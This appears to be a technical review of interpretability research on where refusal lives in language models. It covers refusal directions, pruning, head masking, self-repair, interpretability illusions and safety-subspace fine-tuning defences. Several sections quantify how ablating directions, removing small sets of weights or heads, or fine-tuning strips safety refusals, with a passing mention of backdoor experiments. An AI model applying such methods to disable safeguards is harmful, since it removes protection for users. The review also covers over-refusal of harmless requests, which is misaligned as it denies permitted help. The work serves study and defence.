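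The added inputs changed the activations for harmful images much more than for harmless ones, and this difference grew in roughly the same layers that separate harmful from harmless text. This suggests the model could already refuse harmful images using what it had learned from text, but needed the added inputs to activate that ability. The same layers could still use different directions for text and images, so the result doesn't show how many directions are involved.

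### One direction for refusing, many for recognising harm

A model can have many directions for recognising harm in images and still have a shared refusal direction. One direction might respond to weapons and another to drugs, with later layers combining these signals along the refusal direction. Text-only models may similarly combine several judgments of harm into one decision.

For example, suppose each of 20 kinds of harmful image has a component of 1 along its own direction at layer 10. By layer 20, the model has written a component along r equal to three times the sum of those 20 components, and it refuses when the component along r exceeds 2. Ablating r at layer 20 stops every refusal, so the count there is 1. The count at layer 10 is 20, because stopping every refusal there means ablating all 20 directions, as in the earlier example with five kinds of harmful prompt.

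Text could give a low count at the earlier layer if safety training taught the model to combine different kinds of written harm there. This would explain how a mixture of harms could raise the count for images but not for text. The final step may still be the same for both, because the model answers in text either way. Refusals of images begin with much the same words as refusals of text, so if similar opening words concentrate refusal in a few directions, they should do so for images too.

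This explanation fits the earlier findings that ablating text neurons also reduces refusals of images, and that a single direction at layer 20 accounts for nearly all of the net effect on image refusals in Qwen2.5-VL. It explains less clearly why a curve would keep falling at a late layer, unless some of the signals have not yet been combined there.

### Experiments that would decide

The most direct check would be to ablate the text refusal direction at every layer, measure how many refusals of harmful images remain, and then ablate directions computed from images as well. If ablating the text direction stops most refusals, the two modalities share it, and a high count from another method must reflect something else. If most refusals stop only when the image directions are ablated too, refusing images depends on separate structure.

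Researchers could test whether images simply vary more than text by repeating the sweep and its random control with a harmless concept. They might take photographs of 21 kinds of sport from several collections, mix them with other photographs, and ask the model whether each shows a sport. If recognising sport also takes 50 directions, they can infer little about safety from the high count for harm. A written version of the task would show whether the difference between text and images extends beyond harm.

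Running the sweep on one kind of harm at a time would test how mixing categories affects the count. Each run would need the same number of images, because a larger set can by itself reveal more directions. If one category needs two directions and 20 categories need 40, the count mostly measures the variety of the images. Researchers could also check whether intervening on the directions from one category stops refusals in another, as it should if those directions carry the decision to refuse.

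For the offset, the sweep could move each component to the image average, μ, instead of to zero:

h′ = h − v(v·(h − μ))

If images have an average component of 8 along a direction v, mean ablation changes a component of 11 to 8, which is still within the normal range for images. A much lower count of directions under mean ablation would mean that the original ablation had disrupted the model mainly by removing what all images have in common.

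Training a model to refuse harmful images and then repeating the sweep would also help. If the count was high only because the model had no mechanism for refusing images, training should concentrate the effect in fewer directions. For a quicker version of this test, researchers could run the sweep on the same model with and without the added inputs that Li, Yao and colleagues trained.

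## Do few directions mean few components?

A model can carry refusal along few directions but use many components to produce it, or the reverse. The directions describe the signal in the residual stream, and the components are the neurons, attention heads or layers that write that signal. In text models, the evidence suggests that refusal uses few directions and a small share of the components, though that share still includes thousands of neurons.

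### Two extreme cases

A signal can lie along one direction and still be distributed across many neurons. A neuron in an MLP computes one number and multiplies it by a fixed output vector, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. Suppose 10,000 neurons each add 0.001 along the same direction r when a request is harmful, and nothing when it is harmless. Together they add 10 along r for a harmful request. Every difference between harmful and harmless activations points along r, so the table of differences has rank 1, and ablating r removes the whole signal. Removing one neuron only lowers the total to 9.999. If the model refuses when the total exceeds 5, it keeps refusing until 5,000 neurons are removed.

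Now suppose that only 50 neurons cause refusals. Each responds to a different kind of harmful request and writes along a direction perpendicular to the others. The table of differences has rank 50, so the signal has 50 directions. It is still localised, because removing those 50 neurons, out of about 350,000 in the MLPs of Llama 2 7B, stops every refusal.

The second case depends on the neurons responding to different requests. If all 50 always responded together and with equal strength, their outputs would add up to the same vector every time, and the rank would be 1. Rank measures how many independent ways the signal varies between prompts, regardless of how many neurons produce it.

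### Why neuron counts depend on the axes

The direction (1, 0, 0, 0) has one nonzero entry. If we rotate the axes, the same direction can become (½, ½, ½, ½), with four nonzero entries, but the subspace it spans still has dimension 1. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a direction can be spread so evenly that each entry holds only 1/4,096 of its squared length.

The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so we learn little about the model by counting its entries. Counting the neurons inside an MLP is meaningful, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and rotating them would change what the network computes. But features can still lie along directions rotated away from the neuron axes, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a search method that allows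 for this, called distributed alignment search, in which several neurons can represent one variable together.

A search that tests neurons one at a time can therefore find nothing even when a signal is present. In the example with 10,000 neurons, each neuron's effect would be lost in the noise. Larger effects can also be missed. Suppose 20 neurons each add 1 to a refusal score, and the model refuses when the score exceeds 5. Removing one neuron leaves a score of 19, so no test shows a change in behaviour, although these neurons cause every refusal. Stopping the refusals requires removing at least 15 neurons at once. Something similar may explain why Li and colleagues found no image neurons in Gemma 4 31B, a model that refuses most harmful images.

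### What share of the model produces refusal?

The first widely cited estimate came from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They gave each weight in two Llama 2 chat models a score for how much the loss on a set of refusals would change if that weight were zero:

score = |weight × gradient of the loss|

They scored each weight a second time using ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing these weights, less than 3% of the total, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Without the second score, removing the weights that ranked highest for refusals cut accuracy to about 35%.

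Wei and colleagues also split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which they call ranks, and removed those that mattered for refusals but were perpendicular to those that mattered for ordinary use. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix, about 2.5%, was enough to weaken refusal. In one setting, removing six per matrix led the model to comply with 71% of harmful requests and left its accuracy at 58%. Llama 2 7B has 224 such matrices in its layers, so six per matrix is up to 1,344 ranks in total. The edit is low-rank within each matrix but spread across the whole model, so we can't infer from the 2.5% figure how many directions refusal occupies in the residual stream, or that it is located in one place.

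Safety also depends on other weights. When Wei and colleagues froze 67% of the weights, chosen by their importance for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary examples, harmful requests still succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Fine-tuning could therefore make the model comply by changing only the weights that weren't frozen.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted MLP neurons instead of weights. They compared versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B before and after safety training, and ranked neurons by how much their values differed while the models wrote replies. They then ran the earlier version but replaced the values of the top 20,000 neurons with those from the safety-trained version. This recovered over 90% of the safety-trained version's score, although these neurons made up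 only 2.9–5.7% of the total. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no effect.

The top neurons also overlapped by more than 95% between training runs with different random seeds. However, the safety training in this study only rescaled values inside the MLPs, so we can't tell from it whether safety training normally changes attention as well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real models often go through full fine-tuning, whose effects on these neurons are unknown.

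### The count depends on the unit

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, March 2026) shows how much these percentages depend on what researchers count. The team gave each part of Llama 3.1 8B an on-off switch and used gradient descent to find a small set of parts whose removal stops refusal. They searched over attention heads, neurons, and both together. "Neuron" here means any single output of a weight matrix. The table shows the share of parts removed, the share of harmful requests that then succeeded, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which was 69.7% before removal.

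| Parts the search could remove | Heads removed (%) | Neurons removed (%) | Harmful requests that succeed (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons | 3.03 | 0.79 | 96.9 | 64.2 |
| Heads only | 8.89 | – | 60.2 | 59.3 |
| Neurons only | – | 0.32 | 96.1 | 64.2 |

Removing 0.32% of neurons was enough when the search could remove only neurons. When it could also remove heads, it removed more than twice as many neurons and about 31 of the 1,024 heads, for almost the same result. The second search missed the smaller neuron-only set even though that set was available to it, so these percentages are upper limits on how many parts need to be removed.

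There may also be no single correct set of components. Two methods described earlier for selecting 1% of a model's weights picked almost entirely different weights, yet either selection could install refusal.

Yu and colleagues also tried the reverse test, keeping only a small circuit and switching off everything else. With 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons left, no harmful request succeeded, and they conclude that this circuit is enough to produce refusal. But a model that writes nonsense also gives no harmful answers. In one of their experiments on backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), a failed search reduced attack success to 0% only because the model had collapsed, scoring 0% on a mathematics test. The removal results are more convincing because the models kept most of their general ability.

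### Heads, MLPs and layers

Some studies trace refusal to a small number of attention heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranks heads by how far their output at the last token extends along the refusal direction, and reports that masking a small subset of the top-ranked heads bypasses the model's safety training. This method finds several components from one direction because several heads write along it.

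Heads can also suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) looked for such heads in reasoning models. Setting the contribution of the top 3% to zero reduced the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%. Doing this to too many heads could make the models' text collapse.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari reported that attention matters much less than MLPs. They copied weights from RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained model, into the 28-layer model it was trained from. They then tested the hybrids on 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the original model answered.

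| Weights copied from the safety-trained model | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 |
| MLPs, all layers | 61 |
| Attention and MLPs, first half of the layers | 24 |
| Attention and MLPs, second half of the layers | 44 |
| MLPs, layers 8–11 | 13 |
| MLPs, all except layers 0–3 | 64 |

These results may be compatible with the findings about heads, because masking a head tests whether refusal needs it, while copying weights tests which of the changes made by safety training can produce refusal in the original model. Attention has to carry information about the request to the last token, so removing the heads that carry it could stop refusal even if safety training hardly changed them.

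Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is concentrated around layers 8–11. When they added MLPs in blocks of four layers, always choosing the block that increased refusal most, they added layers 8–11 first in all six main searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of prompts. But the evidence for this is weak. In one pair of models, layers 8–11 alone restored 13 refusals and layers 20–23 alone restored 11, a difference that could easily be chance. In the other pair, based on Llama 3.1 8B, no single block restored more than 2 of 30 refusals, while all eight blocks together restored 21 on one set of prompts, which looks more like a mechanism spread over many layers.

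The effect of a block also depends on which others are present, so testing each one alone can't show how much of the refusal it accounts for. Adding layers 16–19 to layers 8–11 raised the number of refusals from 13 to 29, although layers 16–19 restored at most 7 on their own. We would expect this if the blocks add to a shared signal that must pass a threshold. Adding layers 0–3 last lowered the number from 64 to 61.

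Information about harm is more widespread than control over refusal, so a component that detects harm does not necessarily help to produce refusal. Wei and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B, and over half of the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers stopped refusal less effectively than removing the weights that Wei and colleagues had selected.

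### Self-repair

When researchers remove one component, later ones sometimes compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this on ordinary text by ablating individual attention heads. They first calculated each head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the score of the correct next token. They then replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text and measured how much the score changed:

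self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score, and ablating it reduces its direct effect to about 0. If the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes. It was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so the correct token's score rose after the ablation.

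Part of the repair happens without a backup component. Before computing token scores, the model divides the activation by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so this step scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head directly contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and scaling that up by 2% gives 14.79. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so rescaling has repaired more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

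Other components also change what they do when some are ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated three heads in GPT-2 Small that copy a name from earlier in the text. Two later heads that normally suppress such copying accounted for 39% of the repair, because they had less copying to suppress and so lowered the name's score less.

Self-repair can make a count of components too low or too high. Testing one component at a time gives too low a count, because backups hide the effect of each removal and are themselves inactive until something else fails. This is why Li and colleagues repeated their search after switching off the neurons they had already found. Counting how many components must be removed before refusal stops can give too high a number, because it includes backups that play no part in normal refusals.

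Counts of directions have the same problem, because later layers can restore a direction that researchers ablate at only one layer. Ablating at every layer prevents this, but it does not rule out a backup along a different direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* removed a safety direction at three points in every layer, and the models still refused many requests that they could not properly answer. Those refusals must depend on something else, which could be a separate mechanism that is always active or a backup that appears only after the ablation. Measuring the other direction before and after the ablation would help to tell which.

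### Interventions can use pathways the model does not

Changing a subspace can also alter behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x):

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

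They then patch the network, which means running it on one input and replacing the component along a chosen direction with its value from another input. Suppose the input is 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and the patch comes from an input of 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5). They patch along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the disconnected and dormant units. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The dormant unit is now active because v combines it with the disconnected unit, whose value differs between the two inputs. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if they had replaced the third unit's value, although v does not involve that unit.

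Ablation can mislead in the same way. Removing the component along v from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), so the output is −1 + 1 = 0. A researcher who saw the signal disappear might conclude that v had carried it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, the model completes it with the other name. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John hands some milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search to find two directions that seemed to encode the order of the names, one inside an MLP and one in the residual stream. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

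| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8.0 |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7 |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, had the opposite effect. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself. Such parts are common inside MLPs. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on the output. The residual-stream direction passed similar checks, and Makelov and colleagues argue that patching there is less prone to this illusion.

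*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. It attributes the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The small network gives some support to the objection about the definition. Makelov and colleagues concede that after a suitable rotation of its hidden units, v takes the role of the unit that carries the signal, so the distinction between real and illusory pathways is artificial in that example. They reply that in a real model, the rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

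Even if Wu and colleagues are right about the definition, the example shows that changing a behaviour by intervening on a direction does not prove that the model normally uses that direction. The risk of wrongly inferring that it does is greatest when researchers find the direction by optimising for an effect on behaviour, especially inside MLPs. Steering carries the same risk because it can push a dormant direction to values it never reaches on ordinary prompts.

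Ablating the difference in means is safer because a dormant direction has about the same value on harmful and harmless prompts, so it nearly cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. In the small network, the difference in means points along (1, 0, 1), which includes the unit that carries the signal and leaves out the dormant one. The main single-direction results on refusal use this method in the residual stream, so they are less vulnerable than the extra directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient descent. Some of those directions are perpendicular to the difference in means, so harmful and harmless prompts have the same average value along them at that layer. However, a prompt alone could suppress one of them, so at least that one can change without an artificial intervention.

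### What a low-rank result says about location

If ablating one direction at every layer stops refusal while replies stay coherent, the model needs the part of its activations along that direction to refuse those requests. The result does not show how many components write to the direction or read from it. The layer where ablation works best is also not necessarily where the signal originates. Layers 5 to 11 may have gradually built up a direction that works best at layer 12, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream.

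Researchers can relate the number of directions to the number of components by splitting up the activation's projection onto r, which is the sum of what each head and neuron has written along r. They could rank these contributions and count how many make up 90% of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. A count of 50 neurons would mean the signal is localised as well as low-rank, while 10,000 would mean it is distributed. This count would include only components that write directly to r. To find the earlier components that supply them with information, researchers would still need to remove components in groups, using random groups of the same size as a control.

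## Can the safety directions be separated from everything else the model does?

A small subspace that controls refusal may also carry things unrelated to safety. If it does, researchers cannot remove, protect or strengthen it without changing those things too. This matters for fine-tuning because training a chat model on new data, even harmless data, can weaken its refusals, and several defences try to prevent this by protecting a "safety subspace" of the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a subspace that carries only safety in five models and did not find one. Their results weaken the case for some of these defences but are compatible with the existence of a refusal direction.

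### Projecting updates onto the alignment subspace

The five models were Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. For each weight matrix, the researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's to find the change made by alignment training. They then used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of this change by size. The top k directions, written as the columns of a matrix U, form the candidate safety subspace.

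They then fine-tuned the chat model on new data and split the resulting update, Δ, into two parts:

Δ = UUᵀΔ + (Δ − UUᵀΔ)

The part UUᵀΔ lies inside the subspace, and the rest of Δ is perpendicular to it. Adding only UUᵀΔ to the chat model shows how much of what the model learned lies inside the subspace.

The researchers trained one copy of each model on 20,000 maths problems and another on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. They measured maths accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and had GPT-4o-mini score replies to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. As controls, they built subspaces from k randomly chosen singular vectors of the same matrix and from the top k singular vectors of a random matrix.

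The subspace contained about the same share of the squared size of the harmful and maths updates, and random subspaces contained about as much. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain a larger share of the harmful update than of the maths update.

The top directions had more effect on behaviour than random ones. The table, calculated from the researchers' published scores, shows how much of each update's effect remained when they kept a quarter of the directions. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, the full update raised maths accuracy from 47% to 61%. The top quarter raised it to 53%, which is 6 of the 14 points, or 43%. The random columns use randomly chosen singular vectors of the same matrix.

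| Model | Maths, top quarter (%) | Maths, random quarter (%) | Harm, top quarter (%) | Harm, random quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43 | 21 | 46 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27 | 18 | 35 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 14 | 32 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35 | 13 | 39 | 24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 30 | 36 | 10 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, because any weight change along them has a large effect. This fits Qwen2.5 1.5B well. Averaged over the five models, though, the top directions beat random ones by about 21 percentage points for harm and only 10 for maths. The maths figures are imprecise, since the full update raised Qwen2.5 7B's maths score by only 7 points, and a one-point change in that score moves the model's figure by 14 percentage points. The top directions clearly aren't specific to safety, but they may still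 amplify harmful updates somewhat more than useful ones.

This subspace is probably not specific to safety, because alignment training also teaches much else. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, it raised maths accuracy from 21% to 47%. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned two Llama base models only on replies labelled safe, took the subspace from that change, and found the same pattern. But this training did not make the models very safe. Llama 2 7B's harm score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while the chat model's was 1.74, so the change may have contained little of what makes the chat model refuse.

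### Removing harm from a mixed update

Someone who fine-tunes a model may not know that some of the training examples are harmful. To simulate this, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. If that part contained the harm, removing it should make the model safer without making it worse at maths.

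Removing the top directions reportedly reduced maths accuracy and harmfulness at similar rates. Maths accuracy fell faster than it did when random directions were removed.

The published scores for this training set rise with the fraction of directions, so they appear to show the effect of keeping directions rather than removing them. They can still be compared with the controls. In Llama 2 7B, the full update raised maths accuracy from 20% to 30% and the harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. With the top half of the directions, the figures were 25% and 2.15, and they were identical with half of the directions from a random matrix.

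General damage to the models does not explain these results. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU scores stayed at 61–62%, and the model refused only 3–4% of harmless prompts. Projecting the update in one layer at a time, across ten layers, did not separate safety from maths in any of them. The findings also held in a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained for safety with direct preference optimisation.

### Measuring the overlap between subspaces

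The failure of one candidate subspace doesn't rule out a better one. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the updates with one another, using a measure called mode subspace overlap. For each update, they took the fewest directions that hold a chosen share of its squared size. If the columns of Q₁ are the k₁ directions for one update and the columns of Q₂ are the k₂ directions for another, then

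overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of ½.

Random subspaces also overlap. In a space of d dimensions, the average overlap between random subspaces of k₁ and k₂ dimensions is max(k₁, k₂)/d. With d = 4,096, this is about 0.0005 for two planes but 0.5 for two subspaces of 2,048 dimensions, so an overlap means little without this baseline.

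Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning have opposite effects on safety. If safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap more than any other pair. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the chat models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped the most.

The maths and harmful updates may instead be alike because both started from the same chat model, whereas the alignment update came from a separate and much more extensive training process. This doesn't explain the result for the models trained only on safe replies, where the maths update overlapped most with the safety update.

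To test activations, the researchers ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful text, through the chat model and two fine-tuned versions. They recorded the activation at the last generated token. If harmful prompts had their own subspace, the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than with maths. They did in some cases, but in others a harmful set overlapped more with maths. Results were similar in Qwen2.5 1.5B when harmless prompts from a refusal dataset replaced the maths problems.

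### Why a refusal direction can still exist

A single direction can separate two sets of prompts even when the sets overlap heavily. Suppose harmful prompts vary along ten perpendicular directions, e₁ to e₁₀, and maths prompts vary along e₁ to e₉ and e₁₁. The sets share nine of their ten directions, so their overlap is 0.9. If every harmful prompt has a component of 5 along e₁₀ and every maths prompt has a component of 0, then e₁₀ separates them perfectly. Ablating e₁₀ removes that difference and leaves the nine shared directions unchanged.

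Two sets of prompts can be separable even when the overlap between their subspaces is 1. If harmful prompts and maths prompts use the same ten directions, but harmful prompts have a component of +5 along e₁₀ and maths prompts have −5, the subspaces are identical and e₁₀ still separates the sets. The overlap measure compares only which directions the activations use, not where along them each set lies.

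The linear classifiers that Wei and colleagues trained on single attention heads in Llama 2 are a counterexample to Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs".

In an appendix, the paper makes a narrower claim that fits the evidence better. It accepts that researchers can find directions that strongly affect refusal in a given model, at particular layers and on particular prompts, but disputes that these directions form a stable subspace that is unique to safety and survives fine-tuning. Ablating one direction in a fixed model doesn't test either of those properties.

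### Defences that protect or strengthen a subspace

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, a 2025 paper on safe fine-tuning, describes the defender's goal as improving a model on a new task while preserving its behaviour on harmful prompts. A safety subspace could help with this even if it also carried other behaviour, as long as the defence did not depend on separating the two.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, built a defence for LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that learns a low-rank change to each weight matrix. They call the difference between the chat and base weights V, and project the fine-tuning update onto it in layers where the projection would change the update most:

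Δ′ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀΔ

In practice they use a faster formula, Δ′ = VVᵀΔ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, the faster version gave a harm score of 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the exact version gave 1.18.

Neither formula requires choosing a rank, but the faster one keeps more of the update along the top singular directions of V. It multiplies the update's component along each singular direction by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is that direction's singular value. If V has singular values of 0.3 and 0.1, then ‖V‖ is 0.316 and the multipliers are 0.28 and 0.03. The formula also shrinks the whole update whenever all the singular values are below 1, so part of the protection could come from making a smaller change to the model.

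The projection experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues make this alternative more plausible. In all five models, keeping the top quarter of the alignment directions preserved more of a harmful update's effect than keeping a random quarter. If updates inside the alignment subspace were safe, one would expect the opposite.

Safe LoRA is sensitive to the similarity threshold used to choose which layers to project. Hsu and colleagues projected about 11% of layers in Llama 2 7B, but needed up to 35% in Llama 3 8B for a good balance of safety and usefulness. *SafeMERGE* (2025) compares Safe LoRA with another defence, tuning the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0 for Llama and Qwen models.

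Low-rank extrapolation works differently. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, strengthen the main directions of the alignment change before anyone fine-tunes the model:

W′ = W_base + Δ_align + αUUᵀΔ_align

With α set to 1.25, the top k directions count 2.25 times as much as before. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning a version of Llama 2 7B on five datasets. The "obedient identity" data trains the model to adopt a persona that follows every instruction.

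| Fine-tuning data | Without extrapolation | With extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 11 | 0 |
| Dolly, general instructions | 52 | 7 |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 32 | 9 |
| Obedient identity | 84.3 | 42.3 |
| Harmful examples | 63 | 9 |

The model also learned the new maths task almost as well, reaching 36.5% accuracy instead of 37.1%. The top directions can carry more than safety, but the method needs them to carry enough of it to survive later fine-tuning without making the model much worse at other tasks.

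Perin and colleagues used k = 6 directions in each weight matrix. This was the smallest number that brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's when the directions were added to the base model. A looser threshold could give a smaller k. The count applies to each matrix separately, so it does not mean that six directions in the residual stream carry safety.

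They also argue that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting these top directions. As evidence, they measured the top k directions' share of the total weight change, for k = 10, 100, 500 and 2,000. The share fell after fine-tuning in every case, and models where it fell further lost more safety, most clearly at low k. But the share can fall even if the safety component stays the same. For example, if the alignment change has length 4 inside the subspace and 3 outside it, its total length is 5 and the share is 0.8. If fine-tuning raises the outside part to 7.5, the total is 8.5 and the share drops to 0.47, though the inside part is still 4.

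### A refusal subspace built from gradients

Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill an opponent in a video game. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these refusals by separating such requests from harmful ones during training.

One study calculated the training gradient for each of 200 harmful prompts paired with a refusal, and stacked these gradients as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's top ten singular directions form the refusal subspace. During training, the method removed the part of the gradient inside this subspace for harmless requests that look harmful, and left the gradients for harmful and ordinary requests unchanged.

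The researchers compared three sets of 200 examples in Llama 2 7B to find out what the subspace represents. The table shows the percentage of squared gradient length that lies in the top ten directions, before and after subtracting the average gradient.

| Training examples | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with refusals | 78 | 59 |
| Harmless prompts with the same refusals | 57 | 32 |
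| Harmless prompts with helpful answers | 29 | 24 |

Pairing harmless prompts with refusals nearly doubles the concentration of the gradients, which supports Labunets' argument that similar refusals concentrate the changes training makes. Harmful prompts concentrate the gradients further, so wording is only part of the explanation. The "refusal subspace" therefore probably contains both refusal wording and information about harm.

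The method still works moderately well. For Llama 2 7B, the table gives averages over five tests of harmless requests and the percentage of safe replies on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Training method | Harmless requests answered (%) | Safe replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 85.5 | 96 |
| Removing one direction | 86.2 | 95 |
| Removing ten directions | 87.4 | 95 |
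| Ten directions plus a loss that separates activations | 90.9 | 96 |

Removing ten directions beats removing one by only 1.2 percentage points, and the number of directions may not explain the difference. The single direction was the average harmful gradient in each small training batch, so it was noisier than the ten directions, which were computed from 200 examples and kept fixed. Results changed little when Chen and colleagues varied the number of directions around ten or built the subspace from other collections of harmful prompts.

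A simpler method showed that answering harmless requests and responding safely to harmful ones are closely linked. When the researchers halved the weight of harmful examples in training, the model answered at least as many harmless requests as before on four of the five tests, but safe replies on JailbreakBench fell from 96% to 86%. Removing the subspace only from selected examples avoided most of this drop. A subspace can therefore be useful for changing one behaviour, but this doesn't show that it carries only that behaviour.

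### Side effects of ablating a refusal direction

Ablating the difference-in-means direction in Llama 3 8B lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 4.1 points, so the direction seems to affect more than refusals of harmful requests. The caution that helps a model refuse may also help it avoid repeating misconceptions.

Part of that loss came from a crude choice of direction. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a direction to have fewer side effects, and it stopped about as many refusals but lowered the score by only 1.8 points. An even better direction might reduce the loss further, so the side effects of any one direction give only an upper limit on how much refusal and other abilities must share.

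Other side effects, including some of the losses on mathematics and science tests in reasoning models, may come from the unusual state that ablation creates. Setting the component to its average on harmless prompts, instead of to zero, would help to test this. If the losses remained, they would be better evidence that the direction also carries information the model needs for those tasks.

### Small subspaces miss harm and large ones remove too much

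The more directions safety behaviour involves, the harder it is to separate from everything else the model does. Suppose "stabbing" is the vector (3, 0, 4) and "surgery" is (0, 3, 4), where the third entry represents cutting into a body. Removing the first axis leaves "surgery" unchanged, but "stabbing" keeps 64% of its squared length. Removing the third axis as well erases "stabbing", but also removes 64% of the squared length of "surgery".

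In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) found this trade-off in image generators, where a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide the picture. Some safeguards remove the same "unsafe" subspace from these vectors for every prompt. The researchers tested this approach on Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder, using 30 words or phrases for each of seven unsafe categories, including violence, hate and self-harm.

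They measured effective rank, another soft count based on singular values. If pᵢ is each direction's share of the total squared length, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank of the earlier example, with singular values 10, 3, 1 and 1, is 1.47. Each unsafe category had an effective rank of about 22, and all seven together had an effective rank of 187. These numbers depend heavily on the length of the word lists, because 30 centred vectors can have a rank of at most 29, and 210 can have a rank of at most 209. The results show that the words are varied, but not how many directions it takes to represent unsafe content in general.

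Subspaces for different unsafe categories had an average overlap of 0.028, close to the 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and well below the 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. When Park and colleagues built a subspace from six unsafe categories, it covered the seventh much less well than those six, and adding directions did not close the gap.

Larger subspaces also did more damage to harmless content, especially topics such as boxing, surgery and military history, which are close to the unsafe categories. A linear classifier trained to recognise unsafe terms caught 94.5% of those it had not seen before, but it also flagged 27% of these related harmless terms and 3.4% of unrelated ones. The same trade-off appeared in two other text encoders.

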